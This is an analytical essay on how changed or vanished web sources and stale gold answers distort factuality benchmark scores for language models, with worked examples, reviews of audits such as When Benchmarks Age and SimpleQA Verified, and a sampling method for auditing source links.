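Scientific journals have a firmer tradition of printing corrections, but some publishers skip them. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, list 163 articles that publishers altered after publication without any notice. Of the 32 newest cases, only eight are classed as changes to figures, data or text. Nineteen, all from the publisher MDPI, concern the record of the editorial process. In 16 of those, MDPI moved articles out of special issues whose editor was also one of the authors. MDPI disputes that this counts as a stealth correction. In the Elsevier cases, the publisher replaced images without a notice and retracted the articles 4 to 12 months after somebody noticed. Volunteers found all these cases by chance, so they can't be used to estimate how often publishers make such edits. The answers to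 most factuality questions would stay the same after these edits, but the answer to a question about who edited a paper or when a journal accepted it might not.

The clearest recent cases of pages changing when the facts did not are on US government sites. In October 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s popular page on the causes of climate change attributed the warming since the Industrial Revolution to greenhouse gases from human activity and noted that natural processes could not explain it. The Associated Press (2025) reported that by December the page listed only natural causes and no longer mentioned fossil fuels.

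According to one sentence left on the page, recent changes "cannot be explained by natural causes alone". That sentence is true, so software that looks for contradictions might well pass the page, but a reader could no longer learn the main cause from it. An EPA spokesperson said the old site was archived and open to the public, but the Associated Press got an error message when it followed a link there. Nobody outside the agency seems to know exactly when the text changed. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, a climate scientist could place the change only between October 8, the date of the last archived snapshot, and December 8.

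The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went further with its page on vaccines and autism, which had long said that research showed no link between the two. On November 19, 2025, the agency revised the page to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). The science had not changed, and the fact-checking site FactCheck.org points out in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* that rigorous studies have repeatedly failed to find a link and that the revised page is misleading. A benchmark that cites the CDC page for the answer "no link" is still right, but the page now appears to contradict it. This change was easy to spot because news outlets reported it within two days.

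Changes to government data have drawn less attention. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) compared federal health datasets with their archived versions, according to The Journalist's Resource. The results are quoted on a forum for users of federal data, in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025). Of 232 datasets, 114 had substantial alterations, and only 15 of those carried any indication of the change. In 106 of the 114, the word "gender" had been replaced with "sex".

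Euronews (2025) adds that it isn't clear whether anyone changed the numbers or only the labels. If only the labels changed, a gold answer taken from one of these tables would still match the figure, but the label would no longer match the question respondents were asked. The two researchers point out that some people answer differently depending on which word a survey uses.

Encyclopedias change all the time, and most of the change doesn't show up in averages. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares 69 articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, as they appeared in November 2025 and September 2026. The median article's length barely changed, but the article on Islam grew from about 20,700 words to 34,500, and the one on Lionel Messi lost more than half of its 427 citations. Wikipedia, SimpleQA's most common source, can also be revised at any time, but it keeps nearly every earlier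 version of an article in a public, dated history. A checker who knows the day an annotator read a Wikipedia article can usually recover the exact wording and see what has changed since.

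## How does source decay get into a benchmark score?

A source page can vanish or change without changing any model's score, because the score depends only on what the grader uses. In a closed-book test, the grader uses a stored answer. In a supplied-text test, it also uses a stored passage, while in a live-search test it uses the stored answer and whatever is on the web that day.

### Closed-book tests

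In the invented question about the Port of Velmouth, the gold answer is four lighthouses, but there have been only three since 2025. The grader compares each model's answer with the gold answer and doesn't check the port authority's web page. It therefore marks a model with recent training data wrong for answering "three" and gives the point to a model with older training data that answers "four".

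A closed-book score is therefore distorted only if some gold answers are stale or were wrong from the start. Dead links make those answers harder to fix later. Without the old page, the owner of the Velmouth item can't easily tell whether to add a date to the question or replace an answer that came from a misreading.

SimpleQA Verified gives some idea of how much such repairs can change a score. Haas and colleagues compared the recorded links with what models with web search found. They corrected some answers and links, deleted questions whose sources they couldn't reconcile, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 over these steps. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. Wrong labels can't explain the whole gain. Nearly half of it came with the acceptable ranges, which also made the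 grading more lenient, and the deleted questions may have been unusually hard.

### Supplied-text tests

Suppose the Velmouth question comes with a 2024 passage that mentions four lighthouses. A model that follows the passage answers "four" and gets the point, while a model that answers "three" because one lighthouse has been decommissioned loses it. This scoring is right for a test of careful reading, but it is misleading as a measure of whether a model's statements are true today.

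*When Benchmarks Age* shows how strongly an old passage can move a model toward an outdated answer. The researchers gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 about 450 time-sensitive questions from BoolQ, once with the supporting passage and once without. They compared the responses with BoolQ's gold answers and with answers they found on the web in July 2025. Without the passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched the web answer 4.4 percentage points more often than the gold answer, but with the passage it matched the gold answer 14.9 points more often.

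Seven of the eight models moved towards the gold answers in this way, and the eighth, Llama-2-7B, barely moved. A passage makes any question easier, but that can't explain the shift, because when the true answer hasn't changed, a correct response matches both the gold answer and the current one and adds nothing to the gap.

### Live-search tests

Giving the model a search engine can make a stale label more harmful. A model that searches well will find the port's updated page, answer "three" and lose the point nearly every time, while one that searches badly and falls back on its memory may still earn it. This can happen in any live-search test that compares responses with stored answers, which is why the FACTS team tried to keep only questions with stable answers.

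In other live-search tests, the grader reads the web too, so the evidence can change after the model has finished, and the score can fall even though the response is the same. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a suitable backpack under $75 or a studio to rent. The grader checks an agent's claims against the pages the agent cited, as they stand at the time of grading. The team graded one saved set of responses three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

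Random variation in the grader can't explain much of this decline. When the team graded another fixed set of responses five times with the evidence held constant, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%. The decline must come mostly from changes on the web, which may include both changed facts and pages that no longer loaded. When the grader can't reach a page, it marks the claim as unverified instead of rejecting it, but missing support can still lower the score. Prices and availability change much faster than the facts in most trivia questions, so scores on SimpleQA-style questions would surely not fall seven points in a month.

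The ranking was more stable than the scores. Huang and colleagues ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and graded each run promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the three agents kept their order. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise comparisons between agents gave the same result. So a live-search test can still compare agents if the organisers run and grade them at about the same time. Comparing a new score with one from the previous year would be much riskier.

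Even a website redesign can affect the result. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) varied the design and workings of three simulated websites while keeping the tasks and content fixed. Agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to the changes.

### Long answers checked claim by claim

Some tests require a biography or an explanation, which no single gold answer can cover. The grader splits the response into claims, looks for evidence for each one, and reports the share of claims for which it found support.

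*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used a copy of English Wikipedia from April 1, 2023, as the evidence for its automatic grader. The copy doesn't change, so anyone can repeat the test, but it becomes outdated. If a footballer changed clubs in 2024 and a model names the new club, the grader will label the claim "not supported", just as it would if the model had invented a club. FActScore uses that label both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims it doesn't mention. Wikipedia already lacked evidence for some true claims in 2023. When Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three.

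Other graders search the current web. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced one that uses each claim as a Google query and has a language model compare the claim with the results. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports an average of 23 claims per response, so grading an average response takes 23 searches, any of which may return different results next time. Suppose all 23 claims are true and the grader finds support for 20 of them, which gives a score of 87%. If the pages supporting two of those 20 claims disappear and the searches find no replacement, the same response gets 78%.

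In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues showed that the choice of evidence can change both factuality scores and the ranking of training methods. They applied five methods meant to improve factuality to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They graded the biographies that the resulting models wrote against web search results, and then against each person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For the methods that produced long answers, switching to Wikipedia lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points. The switch also moved two methods from below the original model to above it.

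The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Age probably explains only a small part of that drop, because a single encyclopedia article contains much less than the web and most facts in a biography are old. Still, anyone who compares a score based on an old Wikipedia copy with one based on live search could mistake a difference in evidence for a difference between models.

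Search-based graders are also wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Two members of the team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, 97% of the grader's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The grader was therefore already rejecting many claims that people would accept, and each lost page makes such errors more likely. The effect of stale gold answers is less predictable, because they can raise one model's score or lower another's.

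### How large is the error from stale labels?

The size of the error depends on how many labels are stale and on how a model answers those questions. Let d be the share of questions with stale labels. Let o be the rate at which the model gives the old answer to those questions, and n the rate at which it gives the current one. Let u be its score on all the other questions.

With the old labels, the model scores (1 − d)u + do. With current labels, it would score (1 − d)u + dn. The first part is the same in both, so the old labels make the score too high by

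d(o − n).

On questions whose answers have changed since the benchmark's answer key was written, a model that gives the current answer more often than the old one gets a score that is too low. If it gives both equally often, the scoring errors cancel out. If it always declines to answer these questions, there are no scoring errors.

In an invented example, a quarter of the labels are stale (d = 0.25), and model A's knowledge is older than model B's.

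| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on unchanged questions (u) | 60% | 62% |
| Gives the old answer on stale questions (o) | 50% | 15% |
| Gives the current answer on stale questions (n) | 10% | 45% |
| Total score with old labels | 57.5% | 50.25% |
| Total score with current labels | 47.5% | 57.75% |
| Error from the old labels | +10 points | −7.5 points |

Model A leads by 7.25 points under the old labels, but model B leads by 10.25 points under the current ones. Because B leads by only two points on unchanged questions, a smaller share of stale labels than the quarter in this example could also reverse the ranking. If the other rates stay the same, A moves ahead under the old labels once more than 5.4% of them are stale.

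The formula assumes that each response contains either the old answer or the new one. A more helpful response might give both, such as "three, down from four in 2024". SimpleQA marks a response incorrect if it contradicts the gold answer in any way, so this one would probably get no credit either.

The same formula works for labels that were wrong from the start, with o as the rate at which a model repeats the mistake. SimpleQA has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so a score could be off by at most around three points in either direction. The actual error is probably smaller, since some of the faulty questions are ambiguous and have no single wrong answer.

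*When Benchmarks Age* measures d(o − n) with the sign reversed, by subtracting each model's rate of matching the gold answers from its rate of matching current answers. The researchers tested eight models on five benchmarks without supplying passages. In 28 of the 40 combinations, the model matched the current answers more often, so the old labels made its score too low.

The study's percentages cover only time-sensitive questions, which made up between 2% and 20% of each benchmark. Scaled to a whole benchmark, the largest error is about three points, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. The example with d = 0.25 is therefore more severe than any case in the study.

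The study also found that updating the gold answers reversed the ranking of two models on the time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA, an older trivia benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B beat Ministral-8B by 38.3% to 29.1% with the original answers, but Ministral-8B led by 37.5% to 34.7% with current ones. There were only about 250 such questions, so the second lead amounts to seven of them. The researchers' method for finding current answers was right in about 90% of the cases they checked, so a lead that small could easily be noise. Across all 11,313 questions in TriviaQA, the change in labels shifts the gap between the two models by less than 0.3 percentage points, which would change the overall ranking only if the models were nearly tied.

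Old labels are likely to lower the scores of newer models most, since those models have had more chance to learn the current answers. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *No News is Good News*. They trained models of the same design on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020, then tested how well each predicted the next word in news text from 2011. Models trained on later pages did worse. Changes in style and vocabulary also affect this test, so it is only indirect evidence about facts.

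### Questions that need several pages

The number of pages a question depends on matters as much as how fast each page disappears. If every page has, say, a 5% chance of disappearing each year, its chance of lasting three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

Some research questions require combining facts from several pages. If each page has a 95% chance of surviving each year, the chance that all six pages needed for a question survive three years is 0.95^18, or about 40%. If either of two pages is enough, the question fails only when both disappear. Each page has about a 14% chance of disappearing within three years, so about 98% of such questions survive.

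In a closed-book test, these figures show how many items the owner could still check. In a live-search test, they can affect scores directly. Suppose a model answers 70% of the six-page questions correctly when every page exists, and none when a page is missing. After three years its score would be about 28%, with no change in the model. (A real model would do somewhat better by remembering or guessing some answers.)

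These calculations assume that pages disappear independently, but pages on the same website often disappear together. If all six pages belong to one site that either survives whole or vanishes whole, the question's chance of survival rises from 40% to 86%. For the question with two alternative pages, sharing a site lowers the chance from 98% to 86%. SimpleQA's rule that sources must come from two domains guards against this. The calculations also assume a constant yearly rate of loss, but pages seem to disappear fastest when they are new.

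The arithmetic is also too pessimistic for well-known facts, because it assumes that no other page can replace a lost one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested a language model that graded answers using the top three search results and could decline to give a verdict. The researchers used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 from HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts, and repeated the searches about three months later.

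Many of the pages had changed. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, on a scale where 1 means all three pages were the same and 0.5 means two of the three were. Yet the grader's error rate changed by at most about one percentage point, presumably because the new pages contained the same facts. Obscure facts have fewer replacement pages. Haas and colleagues point out that the information for SimpleQA's niche questions may exist on only a few websites, and for those questions the survival calculation is probably closer to the truth.

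### Deleting questions whose links fail

Deleting questions with dead links from a closed-book test discards answers that may still be true. It also skews the test towards well-known topics, because pages on large, stable sites such as Wikipedia are more likely to survive than pages on small local sites.

Models also tend to do better on well-known topics. In FActScore's 2023 results, ChatGPT's share of supported claims fell from about 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure.

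Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions based on Wikipedia and 400 based on small websites. A model answers 60% of the first group and 30% of the second correctly, for a total of 48%. Some years later, 1% of the Wikipedia links and 40% of the small-site links are dead, and the benchmark's owner deletes the questions that relied on them. That leaves 594 Wikipedia questions and 240 small-site questions. If the model does equally well on the deleted and remaining questions within each group, its total rises to 51.4%, even though the model hasn't changed.

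Deleting questions with dead links can also remove correct questions and keep outdated ones. If the port of Velmouth never updates its page, the lighthouse question passes the link check with an outdated answer, while a correct question about a defunct local newspaper fails.

The closest real example suggests that the effect on the total score can be small. Haas and colleagues removed 809 of the 2,664 questions then remaining because the publishers of their sources restricted AI crawlers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 54.4 to 55.0. But this is one model, and publishers that restrict crawlers aren't necessarily the ones whose pages disappear, so deleting questions because of dead links could change the score more.

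### Timeless questions

In a closed-book benchmark, losing a question's sources has no effect on the score if the answer can't change and the stored answer is correct. In that case, d is zero in the formula, so the error is zero for every model.

That reply is sound, and it applies to most of SimpleQA. To check the question writers' work, Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to look for answers that might change, and they dropped any question that the second trainer didn't consider timeless.

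Some questions still have stored answers that are incomplete or could change. One asks how many years the character Burt worked in a particular department in the television series *Severance*. It doesn't name a season, so a later season could change the answer. Another asks what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition. The car appeared there in both 2014 and 2015, so a single stored year is incomplete. Historians can also revise a birth date long after the person's death. A benchmark's owner needs evidence to settle such cases, and dead links make that evidence harder to find.

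The defence is much weaker outside closed-book tests with stored answers. A grader that searches the web for every claim will reject a fact that never changes if it can't find a page that supports it. In a live-search test, a question may depend on a fact that is no longer on any page.

A benchmark can defend against decay by asking only timeless questions, but even where this works, it leaves out facts that change. People ask chatbots who runs a company, what a medicine costs and whether a law is still in force. A model could answer every timeless question correctly and still get all of these wrong.

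## How much ground truth in existing benchmarks has gone stale?

Many benchmarks still in use contain questions whose answers change. The broadest count of outdated answers in these benchmarks comes from *When Benchmarks Age*, which Xunyi Jiang and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They examined TriviaQA, BoolQ, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches) and SelfAware (a test of whether models recognise questions they can't answer).

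### How the researchers measured drift

The researchers first looked for time-sensitive questions by asking Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, whether each question had a verifiable answer and whether that answer could change over time. They asked three times and took the majority answer. Three people then labelled 150 questions by hand. The model had identified all the questions they considered time-sensitive, and its overall accuracy was 90%.

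The researchers' software then looked up the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. It tried Wikipedia first, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracted an answer from the results. That worked for only 22.3% of the questions. For each of the rest, Qwen2.5-14B broke the question into two to four smaller ones, searched Google for them, listed the relevant facts, and judged whether those facts were enough. If they weren't, it revised the query and searched again, up to 15 times.

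Finally, a language model compared the gold answers, current answers and tested models' responses in pairs and decided whether each pair stated the same fact. It was right in 97% of the cases that people checked.

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose gold answer differs from the current one. The table gives the published scores. The number of time-sensitive questions and the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

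| Benchmark | Released | All questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Outdated answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The BoolQ score covers only time-sensitive questions, so it does not mean that two thirds of the whole benchmark is out of date. A peer reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age* calculated the shares in the last column and asked the researchers to be open about how small some of them were. The researchers replied that these shares understate the harm, because outdated labels can only affect time-sensitive questions. That is true of those questions, but people nearly always quote a model's score on the whole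 benchmark, and the reviewer's figures are the right ones for judging that score.

### Current answers marked wrong, outdated answers marked right

*When Benchmarks Age* reports the Evaluation Misleading Rate, the share of time-sensitive questions for which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong. The rate ranges from 7.56% for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ to 24.06% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, and it is above 10% for 32 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs.

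This rate leaves out the points that models gain when an outdated answer matches an outdated label. The third measure, the Temporal Alignment Gap, counts both. It is the difference, mentioned earlier, between a model's rate of matching current answers and its rate of matching gold answers. Responses that match both cancel out, which leaves

gap = (current answers marked wrong) − (outdated answers marked right).

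GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer to 130 of TriviaQA's 251 time-sensitive questions and the gold answer to 111, a gap of 19 questions, or 7.6%. Its misleading rate of 19.92% means that it lost points on 50 questions for giving current answers, so it must have gained 31 points for outdated ones. Correcting the labels would raise its score on all 11,313 questions by 19 points, or 0.17 percentage points. The paper also proposes an "EMR-adjusted" accuracy, which would raise the score by 0.44 percentage points. That is too much, because the adjustment restores the 50 lost points without removing the 31 undeserved ones.

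BoolQ's old passages make most models more likely to give outdated answers. They changed Qwen2.5-7B's gap from +2.67% (12 questions) to −12.22% (55 questions in the other direction).

### Two drift scores that can't be right

The same counts can be used to check the drift scores, and two of the scores fail. If a response matches both the gold answer and the current answer, those answers are the same and the question hasn't drifted. If it matches only one, they differ and the question has drifted. Here are GPT-4o-mini's responses to the 450 time-sensitive questions in BoolQ, which it answered without the passages.

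| The response matches | Questions | Has the answer changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 273 | No |
| Only the current answer | 77 | Yes |
| Only the gold answer | 57 | Yes |
| Neither | 43 | Unknown |

Between 134 and 177 of the answers have changed, which is 30% to 39% of the time-sensitive questions. The published score of 64% would require 287 changed answers. The lower end of the range is more likely because BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so once an answer has changed, any "yes" or "no" must match either the old answer or the new one. The other seven models give minimums between 26% and 28%.

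The published score of 24% for Natural Questions is too low. GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer on 192 questions and only the gold answer on 88, so at least 280 of the 798 answers (35%) must have changed.

Both of the doubtful scores also appear elsewhere in the paper, identical to the second decimal. They are the rates at which Qwen2.5-14B gave the current answer on those two benchmarks, 63.78% and 24.19%. Somebody probably copied the wrong numbers into the table. It is also possible that the model comparing the answers was inconsistent, but it would have had to make far more mistakes than the 3% found in the manual check. (SelfAware's score is off by three questions as well, and there an occasional mistake is a good enough explanation.)

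With these corrections, outdated answers make up about 4% to 5% of BoolQ and at least 3.6% of Natural Questions. TruthfulQA, at about 7%, then replaces BoolQ as the most outdated of the five benchmarks, although it came out three years later. The figures hardly support the researchers' claim that newer benchmarks show less drift, since TruthfulQA and TriviaQA have nearly the same drift score despite a five-year difference in age.

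### Errors in finding the current answers

Some of the remaining drift is an error in the method. When the researchers had people check 105 of the retrieved answers, 89.5% were right. A wrong "current" answer will usually differ from the gold answer, so a perfectly good label looks outdated. Suppose that 10.5% of all retrieved answers are wrong and that none of the wrong ones happens to match the gold answer. If m is the measured drift, the true drift is then

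(m − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105).

TriviaQA's 37% would fall to about 30%, and SelfAware's 28% to about 20%.

Other mistakes hide drift. The researchers instructed Qwen2.5-14B to accept information as sufficient even if it was "not the most recent", and to reject it for age only if it was more than a decade out of date. In July 2025 the benchmarks were between two and eight years old, so the software could accept a page as old as the benchmark and confirm an outdated label. The manual check may not have caught this. The paper says in one passage that the checkers judged whether an answer reflected the evidence the search found, and in another that they judged whether it was factually accurate. An answer copied faithfully from an outdated page would pass only the first test.

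The model's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. The figures imply that Qwen2.5-14B flagged 90 of the 150 hand-labelled questions as time-sensitive and that people agreed with 75 of those flags. It wrongly flagged the other 15, which is one in five of the 75 stable questions. On TriviaQA as a whole it flagged only 2.2% of questions, so the hand-labelled sample must have contained unusually hard cases. It found every time-sensitive question in that sample, but it may not do so on the full benchmarks.

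A second count suggests that *When Benchmarks Age* missed some changeable questions. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to recognise questions whose answers can change. It classified 18% of Natural Questions and 6% of TriviaQA as changeable, compared with 10% and 2% in *When Benchmarks Age*. It also classified 12% of SQuAD, 10% of HotpotQA and 17% of MuSiQue as changeable. These figures may be somewhat high, because the program mistook stable test questions for changeable ones twice as often as the reverse. If 6% of TriviaQA's questions are changeable and 37% of those have outdated answers, then 2.2% of the benchmark is outdated instead of 0.8%. That is probably near the upper limit, because the additional questions are likely to be borderline cases whose answers change more slowly.

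A reasonable estimate is that a few percent of the gold answers in most of these benchmarks were out of date in mid-2025. Nobody has measured the share precisely enough to tell whether it is two percent or six for a particular benchmark.

Pletenev and colleagues also list old gold answers next to the answers they found in 2025, and the cases are quite different. For "what city is the next winter olympics in", Natural Questions has Beijing, and the 2025 answer was Milan. That answer also went out of date when the Milan Games took place in February 2026. HotpotQA gives the population of Hong Kong as 7.2 million, and the newer answer is 7.4 million. Whether that counts as drift depends on how strict the grader is. Another benchmark asks where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works and stores the United Nations as the answer. He has since died, so no new answer can replace it, and the benchmark's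 owner can only delete the question or add a date.

### What happened to SimpleQA's 4,326 questions

*When Benchmarks Age* relies on software for nearly every step. Haas and colleagues did much more of the work themselves when they revised OpenAI's SimpleQA into Google's SimpleQA Verified, and they kept fewer than a quarter of the questions.

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
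| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions | 431 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source publishers restrict AI crawlers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove conflicts between sources, other than numbers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Remove conflicts between sources, numbers | 44 | 1,073 |
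| Remove the easiest questions | 73 | 1,000 |

Most of the questions were removed for reasons unrelated to whether their answers were true. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which the team thought was too many. The team also removed 809 questions, 30.4% of those remaining at that stage, because of publishers' restrictions. It did this before comparing sources, so nobody knows how many of the 809 had wrong or outdated answers.

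Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions because their sources conflicted, which is 12% of the 1,218 they checked. OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3% for the whole benchmark. Part of the gap comes from the earlier selection steps. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Questions with wrong gold answers often fit that description, because correct responses to them are marked wrong, so the selection concentrated bad labels in the remaining questions. The 145 also include ambiguous questions with more than one defensible answer.

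For numerical answers, the team required every source to be within 5% of the gold answer. The invented question about Velmouth's lighthouses would fail, because three is 25% less than four. A question about the town's population would pass even if the population had grown by 4% since someone wrote the question. The test therefore finds large mistakes well but misses slow drift.

The team also found invalid or irrelevant source URLs, including a link to an NFT, and removed them or corrected them where they could. They don't report how many there were, though that number would have been the closest thing to a link-rot figure for SimpleQA.

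### Decay and mistakes that were there from the start

An audit that compares stored answers with today's pages can't separate decay from original mistakes. If the gold answer for a school's founding year is 1912 and the linked page gives 1921, only a copy of the page from the time of annotation could show whether the annotator mistyped the year or the page changed.

Haas and colleagues had no such copies. They suspect that SimpleQA's faults arose mainly because its question writers had the wrong incentives and nobody checked the questions enough. That is plausible for a benchmark that had been public for less than a year, but they didn't test it in their audit.

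*When Benchmarks Age* has the same difficulty, although its drift score suggests that the answers were right at release and became outdated later. Historical dates can sometimes show whether an answer was right at release. One of the outdated answers that Pletenev and colleagues found in TriviaQA names Dominic Grieve as the current Attorney General for England and Wales. Grieve left that office in July 2014, three years before TriviaQA came out in 2017, so the answer was already outdated at release. SelfAware has a similar problem because its builders took questions from older datasets, including TriviaQA, so many of its answers are older than its 2023 release date suggests.

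Other answers may never have been right. During peer review of *When Benchmarks Age*, the researchers gave a BoolQ question as an example of an outdated passage. The question is whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British broadcaster's streaming service, and the gold answer is yes. The passage describes a paid subscription that removes the adverts. The researchers call this outdated because viewers can now either watch free with adverts or pay £5.99 a month to avoid them. But a subscription that removes adverts implies that a version with adverts already existed, and the passage doesn't say that anybody had to pay for that version. The passage describes much the same choice that viewers have today, so the gold answer looks like an original mistake.

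Mistakes are common even in math benchmarks, whose answers cannot go stale. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, and the stored answer is nine, which was wrong from the start. The paper also reports errors in SQuAD2.0 and HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting text. Some of the conflicts that a drift study finds in such benchmarks are therefore probably original mistakes rather than stale answers.

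Labels that were wrong from the start and labels that have gone out of date distort scores in the same way, but they need different fixes. A benchmark with many original mistakes needs better annotators and a one-off clean-up, while one with decaying answers needs regular updates or dated questions.

### The missing audits of source links

All of these audits concern answers. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many source links in SimpleQA or TruthfulQA still work and still support the stored answers.

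According to SourcePulse's *TruthfulQA by sylinrl*, a summary of the project's code repository, TruthfulQA's maintainers also updated the dataset in January 2025 and removed the category "Indexical Error: Time", which contained questions whose answers depend on when somebody asks them. They warn that older versions may contain outdated information. *When Benchmarks Age* used 817 questions, the size of the original version, so its drift score for TruthfulQA may include questions the maintainers have since dropped.

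The maintainers' announcement, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, mostly addresses a different fault in the old multiple-choice version, where several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The new version offers one right and one wrong answer. A commenter on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post about that fault, complained that many questions were badly labelled. One of the benchmark's creators acknowledged some mistakes but pointed out that the commenter had given only one debatable example. Checking a sample of a hundred questions against their sources would have done much to settle that argument.

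*Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines* (2023) describes a fact-checking dataset, made with *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* of London, in which each claim comes with the URL of one page of evidence. The paper warns that some of the evidence was valid only for a limited time and that the results may be hard to reproduce, but it doesn't report how many claims this affects.

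Some newer benchmarks will be easier to audit. Annotators for *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae et al., 2025), a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA with 938 questions, recorded up to four source links for each question as they wrote it. They were also told to write only questions answerable with knowledge available by the end of 2023. Even so, the researchers who reviewed the questions found some whose answers could change, and rewrote them to refer to a particular date. They remark that non-experts often overlook this problem. SimpleQA's hired annotators had similar instructions, so SimpleQA probably contains more questions like the one about *Severance*.

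ExpertQA is the exception, because Zhang checked its source links and compared the pages with the claims. That study is a good model for auditing other benchmarks.

### An audit that a small team could run

The first step in checking a benchmark of 1,000 questions with one source link each is to request every address automatically and save the status code, the final address after any redirects, and the text. Zhang used three simple checks to find unusable pages that return a 200 status code. They flag a response if it contains fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the site's homepage, or resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. Together they caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.

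An address that fails this step isn't necessarily dead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up check on 600 addresses that had returned neither a 200 nor a 404, or hadn't responded at all. An automated browser could open 32% of them normally. Another 57% led to paywalls, bot filters or similar barriers on working sites, and only 11% were dead. Almost none of the addresses that returned a 403 (access refused) were dead, compared with nearly half of those where the connection had failed. The kind of failure is therefore worth recording for each address.

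Suppose 700 of the 1,000 questions have a live link and 300 have a failed one. The team draws a random sample of 100 from each group, because the questions with failed links are the most likely to cause trouble, and a random sample of 200 from the whole benchmark would include only about 60 of them.

People then read the page for each sampled question and decide whether it supports the gold answer. If the link failed, they try an ordinary browser and look for the page at a new address on the same site. They count the question as unsupported only if they can't find the page or it doesn't support the answer. Two people should judge each question separately, from the same saved copy. When Zhang compared a person's judgements with an AI reviewer's, the two disagreed in 10 of 57 cases about whether a page was usable. In six of those, the person had judged the live site or a browser's version of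 the page instead of the text the software had saved.

Say that 8 of the 100 questions with live links turn out to be unsupported, and 40 of the 100 with failed links. That makes 48 out of 200, or 24%. But 24% is the wrong estimate for the benchmark, because questions with failed links make up half of the sample and only 30% of the benchmark. (The famous figure of 70% for law journals has this problem.) Each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

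0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 40% = 17.6%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. The standard error is

√(0.7² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 100 + 0.3² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The margin of error is 4.7 points (1.96 times the standard error), so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 22%. The unweighted figure of 24% lies outside this interval.

This calculation treats the questions as independent, which is too optimistic if many of them rely on the same website. One part of Zhang's data included 36 pages from the publisher MDPI, and 35 of them were unusable. Without the MDPI pages, the share of unusable pages in that part would have fallen from 25.7% to 22.7%. Zhang therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole websites instead of single pages, and an auditor whose benchmark relies heavily on a few sites should do the same.

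The recorded sources no longer support 17.6% of the answers. To find out how many answers are wrong, the team has to look up the current answer to every sampled question in other sources, even when the recorded page still supports the gold answer, because an answer can go out of date while its page stays the same.

Suppose the team finds three wrong answers among the questions with live links and four among those with failed links. The weighted share is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 4% = 3.3%, with an interval of very roughly 1% to 6%, which is too wide to be of much use. The team would have to check more than half of the benchmark to get within one percentage point either way.

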